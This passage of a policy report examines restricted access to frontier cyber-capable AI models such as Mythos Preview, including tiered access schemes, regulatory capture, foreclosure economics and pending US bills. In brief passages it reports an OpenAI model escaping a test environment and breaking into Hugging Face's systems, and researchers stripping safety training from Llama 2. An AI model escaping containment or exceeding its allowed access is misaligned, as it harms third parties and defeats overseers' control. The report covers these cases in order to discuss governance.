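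The weakness in HAWK caused no data loss. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the scheme as experimental, and the standards process exists to find such weaknesses before anyone relies on a scheme. The larger versions also remained impractical to break. But many criminal groups and almost any government could afford the $100,000 price. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and published it in July, which was harmless because nobody was using the scheme, but replacing a widely used one could take years.

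### Is the danger a sales pitch?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that some people saw the restricted release of Mythos as a publicity stunt. It traces this suspicion to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, citing the risk of disinformation. RUSI thinks these companies have long been both genuinely worried and eager to impress investors.

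The best reply is that AISI, which has no model to sell, found much the same thing. Restriction also costs the developer money. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it promised participants up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to sell the model generally. It may have hoped to win customers later, but the flaws would still be real. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it.

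A stronger objection is that Mythos Preview was less special than Anthropic implied. According to Schneier on Security, the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. If those models can do most of the same work, restricting Mythos Preview protects less than it seems to. But attackers would then already have much of the ability, and defenders would need help even more urgently. Aisle's result therefore weakens the case for a short list of users, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

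### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has a more detailed plan than releasing a model to a few partners. Its researchers recall in Lawfare that they coined the term "differential access" in a 2025 report to describe deciding who can use a model's hacking abilities in a way that favors defenders. The plan gives developers three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

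| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk models, such as those no better than existing open ones | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage access | Medium- and higher-risk models | Vetted users, with stronger abilities for those who are better prepared |
| Deny by default | Models that could, for example, give ordinary criminals the abilities of a state | A few defenders, after strict vetting and under constant monitoring |

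To choose between them, a developer first grades the model's hacking skill in each area from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-funded state) and uses the highest grade. A model that writes excellent exploits but is poor at everything else therefore still counts as dangerous. The developer then considers how securely each defender could use the model and how many other people depend on that defender.

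The institute's example of managed access has three tiers. Operating system makers and large security vendors get the full model with few safeguards. Smaller vendors, start-ups and independent researchers get a version that will demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable but will not plan a whole attack. Everyone else gets the ordinary model. Anthropic adopted a similar structure in October 2026. It opened three tiers that security teams could apply to and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

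The institute concedes that strict tiers could shut out small security firms and widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. Denying access too broadly could also leave defenders unprepared for an attacker who steals or builds a model. One of the institute's sample programs would give early access, and perhaps money, to many start-ups and established vendors that protect critical infrastructure. The security argument therefore doesn't require limiting access to a few big companies. But judging defenders by how prepared they are will often favor firms that already have large security teams.

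### Why supporters want the government involved

Developers could run these tiers themselves, and the institute's plan was written mainly for them. In a later memo for the same institute, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the federal government to lead because it knows more about the threats. For example, an intelligence agency might learn that a foreign military was probing the software that runs water utilities, which Anthropic might never hear about, and could then give that software's maker priority access. They also say that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appeared less involved in the companies' programs, and that only the government can repair software it wrote for itself.

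The government can also check identities more thoroughly than developers can. A front company for a foreign military can show a developer genuine registration papers, but an intelligence agency may know who controls it. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, urges the administration to give qualified defenders at agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors access that it can verify, log and audit. Anthropic's experience in June illustrates the limits of company checks. When a Commerce Department directive barred foreign nationals from two of its models, the company cut off everyone to avoid the complications of complying, according to RUSI.

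A developer also has its own interest in who gets a model first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners in Glasswing, and all three also offered Mythos Preview to participants through their cloud services. They were sensible choices because so much of the world runs on their software, but outsiders cannot tell how much that counted relative to the developer's own interest. Schneier on Security complains that a private company decided which infrastructure to defend first, and that people who had no say would suffer from its mistakes. After reports that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos, Just Security, an online law and policy journal, similarly argued that self-governance was inadequate.

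Support for a government role goes well beyond the AI companies and their usual critics. In May 2026, more than 60 allies of Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In their letter, they compared AI to nuclear materials and aircraft and said the companies could not be trusted "to police themselves", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Even Sacks, who had helped stop the May draft of the order, accepted that models like Mythos needed some kind of staggered release, according to Hyperdimensional's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*.

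More requests followed the signing of the order. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, wanted officials to have the power to block a release. In July an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and others then asked Trump for an investigation and clear rules for testing models before release. In September it joined organizations as different as Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies in asking the Senate for binding government safety standards.

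These groups were mainly asking for a release gate, and they may not support letting officials choose a model's first customers. In the OpenAI incident, for example, a list of approved customers would not have stopped the model, because it was still in testing.

The reasons for involving the government do not require it to keep everything secret. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, such as vetting experts and controlling where they use a model, but it objects that the June order uses classified criteria to set the threshold for review. The European Union's AI Office can also demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, but its powers to do so are published in the EU's AI Act.

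## The case that government-approved lists protect established firms

Most critics of the new AI lists accept that some models need controls, but they object that a list drawn up with the government also protects the companies already on it, whether or not officials intend that. Economists described the reasons decades ago. Approval costs burden small firms most, and the companies that officials consult get to shape the rules. A rule can also help a company by raising its competitors' costs, and an approved company may have an input that unapproved rivals cannot buy.

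### Approval costs and company size

Much of the work of winning approval is the same for companies of any size. Each has to learn the rules, assign someone to deal with officials, and document and secure its systems. If this costs $2 million a year, a company with sales of $10 million spends 20% of its revenue on it, while one with sales of $10 billion spends 0.02%. The smaller company has to charge more or earn less, and investors who foresee this may never fund it.

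Secret rules probably widen the gap. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* points out that a developer that knows what a review involves can build for it, while others have to guess.

The best general evidence on company size complicates this story. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated how much of their wage bill American firms spend on complying with regulation. They scored 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, used the scores to estimate how much of each occupation's work is compliance, and applied the results to wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance under the narrowest definition and 3.33% under the broadest, which includes tax work.

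Spending as a share of wages rises with firm size and then falls. The share is roughly 47% higher at firms with about 500 employees than at the smallest firms, and 18% higher than at the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1% of wages, mid-sized firms would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%. The largest firms therefore have an advantage over mid-sized ones, but the smallest firms carry the lightest burden.

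Trebbi and colleagues found support for two explanations. Many rules exempt small firms or are looser for them, and large firms save money by assigning compliance to specialists. The study found no sign that differences in enforcement played a sizable part. If AI follows the same pattern, mid-sized companies would struggle most, such as a laboratory that has outgrown any exemption but can't yet spread the cost of compliance across billions of dollars in sales.

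The study measures what existing firms spend each year. It does not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules, building a compliance system and getting to know the regulators, which worries entrants most. Exemptions also work differently for an access list. A small factory exempt from a safety rule can keep operating without paying to comply, but a small security company that never goes through vetting doesn't get the model.

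### Influence over the rules

George Stigler, who proposed the narrower definition of a barrier to entry, also wrote the classic account of how businesses come to control their regulators. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries often seek regulation and that it mostly serves them. A rule that shuts out newcomers may be worth millions to each of a few established companies while costing each customer only a few dollars, so the companies have good reason to lobby and customers have little reason to notice. Stigler added that an industry benefits more from limits on entry than from a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

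Companies can also shape rules without lobbying for them. Most officials can't judge on their own what a new AI model can do, so they ask the people who built it.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, were present when officials discussed the White House framework in August. Their presence doesn't show that they wrote the rules. Officials had already finished the framework by then, so the companies may have learned its contents without changing them.

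The September accord is a clearer case of companies drafting their own rules, since Zuckerberg circulated the first version. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) objects that the accord assigns no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Large AI companies have also called for an exemption from antitrust law, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls a ruse.

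Critics also find the timing of the big US laboratories' warnings about AI risks suspicious. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the warnings come just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode the laboratories' commercial lead. But the companies could be right about the danger and still profit from the rules, and the UK institute's tests of Mythos Preview suggest that at least some of the danger is real.

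### Rules that cost rivals more

A company can try to drive out a competitor by selling at a loss, but it may never recover the money. Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) showed that raising the competitor's costs can work better, because it can be profitable from the first day. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson 2026) traces the modern theory of foreclosure to their work.

Suppose two firms have now entered the market for the security product described earlier, which has 30,000 possible customers. A new rule requires detailed logs of how each customer uses the product. The older firm already has most of the equipment, so the rule adds $30 per customer to its costs, compared with $150 for the newer firm. The figures are again invented, and the profits leave out any approval fee.

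| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $400 | $460 |
| Customers served | 20,000 | 18,500 |
| Older firm's profit | $4 million | $4.6 million |
| Newer firm's profit | $4 million | $2.4 million |

The rule costs the older firm money on every sale but raises its profit by $600,000, because its rival has to charge more and loses customers to the older firm. In this market, the older firm gains from any rule that costs its rival more than twice what it costs the older firm per customer. If the rule cost both firms the same, both would earn less profit. A company's support for a rule that burdens it is therefore weak evidence that the rule is fair to its competitors.

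David Sacks makes a similar argument about open-weight models. On a podcast in August, he warned of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Sacks expects voluntary standards to become law and then to apply equally to open and closed models. A closed developer could comply at some expense, because it can monitor its model and withdraw it. An open developer can do neither after release, so it could not comply however much it spent, and regulators might have to shut its models off.

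Sacks had made a similar charge earlier, while serving as the White House's AI adviser. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Sacks, in a post about state AI laws, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that damaged start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing". Sacks is also a venture capitalist, so he has his own interest in how regulators treat start-ups.

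So far the burden of the review seems to fall mainly on the leading companies. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework would probably require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to work with the administration, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to. If so, the rule burdens the leaders and helps rivals trying to catch up. Some of those rivals are among the richest companies in the world, and Musk and Zuckerberg, who run two of them, lobbied against the May draft of the order.

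### A model that rivals cannot buy

An access list can cut a rival off from an input completely. Besanson, of Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Argentina, has the most explicit model of how an AI company might gain from that exclusion.

The model starts with one laboratory that sells access to its AI model and also sells its own product built on it, so the laboratory competes with its own customers. If the laboratory gives them slower or less reliable service, some of their users switch to its product, but it loses access fees when competitors quit. It degrades their service when the gain from users switching exceeds the lost fees. This is more likely when its own product is very profitable, and less likely when access fees are high or competitors can easily leave.

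Besanson extended the model after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone in April 2026 but limited Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing. A laboratory can now reserve a better model for chosen customers instead of giving some customers worse service on the same model.

The tier gap, τ = (Q<sub>r</sub> − Q<sub>g</sub>) / Q<sub>r</sub>, measures how much better the restricted model is than the generally available one, where Q<sub>r</sub> and Q<sub>g</sub> are their respective abilities. If the restricted model scores 80 on a set of tests and the general one scores 60, τ is 20/80, or 0.25. If the general model scores 48, τ is 0.40.

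Partner exclusivity, κ, is the fraction of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model. It is 0 when everyone can use it and close to 1 when only a few named partners can.

Besanson's Proposition 5 states how the laboratory's gain from foreclosure, G, depends on these numbers when its other service and its presence in the product market stay the same:

- ∂G/∂τ > 0 whenever κ > 0. As long as the laboratory excludes someone, a better restricted model makes the exclusion more profitable.
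- ∂G/∂κ > 0 whenever τ > 0. As long as the restricted model is better, excluding more customers is more profitable.

In the proof, the better model raises the quality of the laboratory's own product and its partners' products by a factor of 1 + τ. Excluded firms' products don't improve, so users leave those firms, and more leave with each further exclusion. The proof that profit also rises with τ depends on an extra assumption about what partners and excluded firms pay for access, which the proposition omits. Besanson also argues that the gain lasts as long as the laboratory withholds the model, because competition between generally available models doesn't erode it.

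For Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, Besanson puts τ between 0.25 and 0.40 and κ at 0.95, so their product, τκ, is between about 0.24 and 0.38. Besanson's April figures give a τκ of about 0.04 for OpenAI's premium tier and 0.03 for Google's. Besanson suggests that a value of τκ above 0.2 should count toward a case for regulation if the company is not open about its reasons, but also acknowledges that restricting a dangerous model can benefit society.

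Besanson stresses that these numbers are illustrative inputs, not estimates of what happened. They measure the scale of the exclusion and do not directly measure financial gain, so a product of 0.38 does not mean that Anthropic gained 38% of anything. The exclusivity figure, κ, also seems too low. Besanson counts about 12 Glasswing partners and more than 300,000 Anthropic business customers, so κ would be above 0.999 under the stated definition. Correcting it would raise the range only slightly, to between 0.25 and 0.40.

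The bigger limitation is that the model has only one laboratory. In practice, a security firm that Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI, Google or an open-weight model, and Besanson accepts that the incentive to exclude weakens when switching is easy. With several laboratories, it is also doubtful that the advantage lasts until the laboratory gives it up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview's first result on one of the UK institute's simulated attacks.

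### When officials choose the list

In Besanson's model, the laboratory gains because it also sells a competing product. Anthropic is a minor competitor in security software, so the main winners from Glasswing's restrictions may be partners such as CrowdStrike. Suppose customers divide equally between a partner's product, an excluded firm's product and buying nothing. If the restricted AI model makes the partner's product twice as attractive, and prices don't change, the partner's share rises to 50% and the other two fall to 25% each. The laboratory has no competing product in this example, so it gains only if it can charge the partner more for access.

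A laboratory that chooses its own partners can bargain over that charge. In the security market described earlier, one approved firm earns $9 million and two earn $4 million each, so the laboratory could ask for up to $9 million from a single partner but at most $8 million in total from two. If officials choose the partner and the laboratory charges it the ordinary price, the partner keeps most of the $9 million. It would earn $5 million more as the only approved firm than as one of two, so it would have reason to lobby officials, rather than the laboratory, to keep a second firm off the list.

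Laboratories dislike government lists more than their critics would expect, perhaps because the lists limit their sales. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organizations that the White House had approved, and that the list was not public and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Willison (2026) quotes a post by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped to draft Trump's AI Action Plan, explaining that laboratories recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Ball added that nobody builds $100 billion data centers to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow". He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* describes,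 but his reasoning holds for any company that sells access by volume.

Government involvement could also make Besanson's assumption of a single laboratory more realistic. A firm that Anthropic rejects can ask OpenAI, but if the same officials approve both companies' lists, one refusal may deny it access to both.

How much this matters depends on what "collaborate" means in the June order, which law firms describe differently. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the partners "government-selected", while Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says they are selected in collaboration with the government. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had told the government about its partners' participation.

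### The favoritism objection

Officials may also choose partners for reasons unrelated to security or profit. On the day Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "a step in the right direction" but said its criteria were unclear, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*.

Six weeks later, after the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the limited release of GPT-5.6, Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) called the arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". Londoño dislikes the Food and Drug Administration's process for approving medicines, but argues that it at least ties decisions to specific risks and that Congress can oversee it. Anthropic got no comparable process. The government justified its directive with verbal evidence, the initial complaint came from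 another private company, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get its models back. Londoño concludes that such unchecked power invites "subjective cronyism".

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reaches much the same view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee, or the president approving a model from a company in which his family had invested while holding back a competitor's. But it accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

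These are warnings about what officials could do. Neither think tank names a company that officials kept off a list for political reasons, though such a case could easily go unnoticed if the list were secret. Anthropic's experience is ambiguous. According to Steptoe, even Ball, who called the June directive "simply cartoonish", could not tell whether it was meant to single out Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Anthropic later attended the August briefing, got its models back on the market and signed the accord.

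Favoritism also differs from entrenchment because it protects companies with good connections. A start-up that has them could benefit while a large company out of favor suffered. Established firms probably do better on average, since they can afford more lobbyists and already sell to the government, but the Anthropic case shows that size doesn't guarantee favorable treatment.

### Who is making the case in Washington

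Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology and the others warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture", and entrench those companies' models. They said this selective sharing also put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader.

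The advocacy groups that wrote the letter asked for disclosure but accepted that officials might need to withhold some details. They were worried mainly about the review of new models and did not discuss how officials choose trusted partners. They also offered no figures or examples of harmed companies. Their call for disclosure is still reasonable, because officials could publish who conducts a review and how long it takes without revealing the tests. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

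Smaller laboratories have mostly made their case through reporters. Nolan found them worried that the safety framework would entrench closed models as the "government-approved" choice. Start-ups that build on other companies' models have a more immediate complaint. *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness*, from Engine, a group that represents start-ups, argues that they need to know the tools they invest in will still be available as they grow. A large company can pay for a backup supplier, but a company with five engineers may have to rebuild its product if it loses access to a model.

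Some critics expect the harm to come later. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) praised the June order for staying voluntary, but warned in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that it could become "a bottleneck only the best-capitalized incumbents can navigate". That warning assumes that models improve gradually, so each release adds little risk, but Mythos Preview's lead over its predecessor in Anthropic's Firefox test looks more like a jump.

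The administration has endorsed the general argument against rules that protect incumbents. In April 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14267, *Reducing Anti-Competitive Regulatory Barriers*. It told agencies to identify regulations that create unnecessary barriers to entry or licensing requirements that unduly limit competition, and to send lists of them to the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the attorney general. The current chairman, Ferguson, now also helps lead the AI task force. But the order concerns regulations, and the AI framework is an unpublished, voluntary arrangement. An approval system can probably avoid that review by staying informal, and the informality also makes it hard for a small company to understand.

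### A voluntary review that exempts open models

Defenders of the framework reply that no company has to take part. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, calls the framework "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A developer that dislikes the terms can release its model without a review, so the framework cannot keep that developer out of the market.

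The review is voluntary on paper, but industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, especially if a safety problem appeared later. The June directive against Anthropic gave them reason to think so. The developer decides whether to take part, so a company seeking early access to its model has no say if it is left off the list.

The exemption for open models is a better reply, because a system designed to protect the largest closed laboratories would be unlikely to exempt their cheapest competitors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Nolan also reports that some think the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others told Nolan that it could hurt those companies if customers saw a government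 review as a mark of quality and avoided models without one, though nobody has yet shown that customers think this way.

The exemption protects developers of open models more than it helps firms shut out of closed ones. An excluded security firm can use an open model instead, but only if one is good enough. Dahlkamp and colleagues reported in August that open models did not yet match the best American ones, but Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) cites two security evaluations from June in which Chinese systems had caught up in cybersecurity. If the evaluations are right, being left off a list harms a firm much less than Besanson's figures suggest.

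However, many of the best open models are Chinese, and the exemption covers only the review of new models. The administration has considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and a rule requiring companies that host them to guarantee their security and accept liability for any breach. A large cloud company might be able to accept that liability, but a small firm that turned to a Chinese model after failing to get on a list probably could not.

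## The case for tiers that any qualified firm can enter

Some people agree that dangerous models need screened users, but also that a list drawn up in private protects the companies on it from competition. They blame this on how officials and developers run the list, so they would keep the screening and change the rules. Any firm that showed it was honest and could keep the model safe would get access, even a security firm with ten employees.

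### Who wants open entry

OpenAI doesn't want government approval of its customers to become the long-term default. When it released GPT-5.6 to a small group in June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had requested it, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI itself screens customers for its security models, so it seems to object less to access tiers than to officials delaying its sales.

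Investors and executives mostly want to know the rules in advance. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that clear regulation would be welcome but "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". A strict rule that never changed would resolve that complaint, even if it kept many small firms out.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write the rules. It accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, but would require public disclosure, let courts review the decision and perhaps let Congress override it. It wants these protections to cover open-weight models and to apply whichever law officials use. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, so safeguards added only to Executive Order 14409 would not have covered that case.

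The Federation of American Scientists would keep the order but change it. It objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners.

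### Six rules for an open list

None of these four proposes a complete system. Their proposals and complaints, together with Besanson's conditions for restricted releases, suggest six rules.

Officials should publish the criteria so that applicants can prepare, or save their money if they have no chance. The Federation of American Scientists wants criteria based on an organization's function. Under such criteria, a tiny company that maintains software used in hospitals might qualify, while a famous consultancy that maintains no software might not.

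Firms should be able to apply directly, without a sponsor. In the invented security market described earlier, a single approved firm earns $9 million and two earn $4 million each. If a newcomer needed the approved firm as its sponsor, that firm would lose $5 million by agreeing and the newcomer would gain only $4 million, so no payment could make the deal worthwhile for both. With two firms already approved, a third would earn $2.25 million and its sponsor would lose $1.75 million. They could make a deal, but the newcomer would have to pay most of its profit to a competitor.

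Approval decisions need deadlines because the models change quickly. OpenAI launched a successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber after about three months, so a firm that had waited two months for approval would have had one month to use the older model before its approved rivals could move to the new one. The June order sets no deadline for choosing partners. A missed deadline also needs a consequence. Automatic approval would let in firms that nobody had checked, so it might be safer to give applicants whose decisions are overdue a weaker version of the model until officials decide.

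A rejected firm should get written reasons and a chance to appeal. The firm would then know what to fix, and officials would find it harder to exclude a firm for its politics if they had to write down a different explanation and defend it. Since the June order doesn't let anyone enforce it in court, Congress would probably have to create the appeal. The appeal would also have to be fast. Besanson estimates that ordinary antitrust enforcement takes five to ten years, by which time the model in dispute would be worthless.

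The administrator should have no stake in the market. A developer may favor its own business partners, and officials may favor their friends. The Federation of American Scientists has in mind federally funded research centers as assessors, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, so they would be less independent of the officials whose work they checked. They would also assess models, not applicants, and whoever judges the applicants needs the same independence.

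Finally, each restriction should have an expiry date. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones in hacking tests, and once attackers can download similar abilities, a restriction does little except protect the firms on the list. An expiry date would require the people who want to keep a restriction to make their case again, rather than leaving excluded firms to persuade officials to end it.

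### When a restricted release counts as a safety measure

Besanson, whose model shows why a laboratory might profit from excluding customers, also proposes a way to separate genuine safety restrictions from commercial ones. A developer that reserves a better model for some customers would have three obligations:

- publish its reasons before the restriction starts
- admit every organization with a comparable legitimate need, without excluding competitors for commercial reasons
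- publish the technical conditions for a wider release, and review them periodically

Regulators would presume that a genuine safety restriction was acceptable if it met all three. These obligations are the fourth part of a plan that also covers equal service quality, openness about how AI assistants choose between competing tools, and fair contract terms.

Besanson judged in April that Project Glasswing met all three conditions because Anthropic had published its purpose, included Google and Microsoft, and committed to a broad release once safeguards were ready. It is doubtful that the project met the second condition. Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic, but including them doesn't show that Anthropic admitted every security firm with a comparable need, such as small firms that compete with CrowdStrike, another partner. Whether it met the third is also debatable, because Anthropic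 said it did not plan to sell Mythos Preview generally.

The obligations might not have applied to Glasswing anyway. Besanson would impose them only on companies that meet four tests, including an integration score above 0.5. The score measures how widely a company competes with its own customers, and Besanson gives Anthropic 0.30 in cybersecurity. Besanson's rule also binds only developers, but a rule for state-endorsed tiers would have to bind the officials who influence the list as well.

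Besanson's appendix explains why regulators shouldn't simply ban restricted releases. A restriction can benefit society even if it also benefits the company that imposes it. In simplified notation, society's total gain is

W = M − (1 − G) × E

where M is the value that the market gets from the model, E is the expected damage if everyone can use it, and G is the fraction of that damage that the restriction prevents. (The printed formula adds the remaining damage instead of subtracting it. This appears to be a sign error, because the accompanying text treats damage as a cost.) A restriction is worthwhile when G × E is greater than the market value it destroys.

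The same formula can compare a short list with an open one. These figures are invented, in billions of dollars.

| Who can use the model | Market value (M) | Damage prevented (G) | Remaining damage | Total gain (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 0% | 8 | 2 |
| A short list of large firms | 7 | 50% | 4 | 3 |
| Any qualified firm | 8.5 | 45% | 4.4 | 4.1 |

The short list is better than no restriction, but the open list is better still, because it recovers half the lost market value while letting through slightly more damage than the short list. In this example, the open list beats the short one as long as it prevents more than about 31% of the damage. Supporters of short lists and supporters of open ones therefore disagree partly about how quickly G falls as the list grows. If one careless firm out of a thousand would leak the model to criminals, G might fall very quickly.

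Besanson's three conditions don't measure G. A company could explain its reasons, admit everyone who qualified and publish a path to release, and still prevent nothing if attackers already had an equally good open model. Besanson's rough estimate of the net effect of restricted cybersecurity models ranges from a $5 billion annual gain to a $5 billion annual loss, with zero in the middle.

### A design with three fixed tiers

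Toh and Jain (2026), of the SAFE AI Foundation, propose a much broader system in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The system would cover all AI, from classroom tools to the most powerful models, and public bodies would run it instead of developers.

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Can the public download the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
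| Exploration | Research and development | Identified users, with stricter controls for stronger models | Sometimes |
| Frontier | Work with serious consequences, such as defense or finance | Vetted organizations, with full records of use | No |

An independent body would grade each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record, and the highest of the four grades would set its tier. A tutoring program with modest knowledge would be in the frontier tier if it could run for days with authority to spend money and send emails. An ordinary coding agent that works unattended for hours probably would be too, so businesses might have to pass vetting for products that anyone can buy today.

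The ban on downloading frontier models reverses the White House's exemption for open ones. Toh and Jain argue that developers lose control of a model once people have copies of it, and that tests of the original reveal little about altered versions. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, for under $200. But an open model is the main fallback for a firm left off a closed developer's list, so the ban would make fair entry to that list much more important.

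MAIAM follows two of the six rules for an open list, since an independent body would publish the criteria. Toh and Jain prefer this to letting developers grade themselves, which is fast but unchecked, and to thresholds written into law, which are slow to change and crude. But they don't explain how an organization would pass the vetting for the frontier tier, how long a decision could take or how to appeal. A start-up could therefore know why a model was in that tier without knowing how to get access to it.

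### Bills in Congress

Congress has not yet turned any of this into law. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced a bill that would require government testing of the most advanced models before release, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The review would be compulsory but shorter than the June order's 30 days. Developers would not need the government's approval to release a model, so the bill would give officials no power to stop a release even if they found a serious danger.

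Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democratic support. It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and a developer's duties would depend on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That should spare most start-ups, though not a laboratory that outgrows the size limit.

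Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add rules to the FRONTIER Act on containing models under development and pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September. The Center for American Progress names this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems it describes.

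Senators from both parties were meanwhile negotiating a stronger measure. Their September draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

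On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, and Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Trump and six technology executives also signed their voluntary accord that day.

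The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House outlined on November 19. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine companies for violations and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stronger rules, which the Senate draft would have prevented. The sponsors promise due process but are still collecting comments on the text. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

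These measures mainly regulate developers. Their sponsors have said much less about who may use a model early, so Congress could pass several of them without giving an excluded security firm any right to apply.

### Gaming, secrecy and people without an institution

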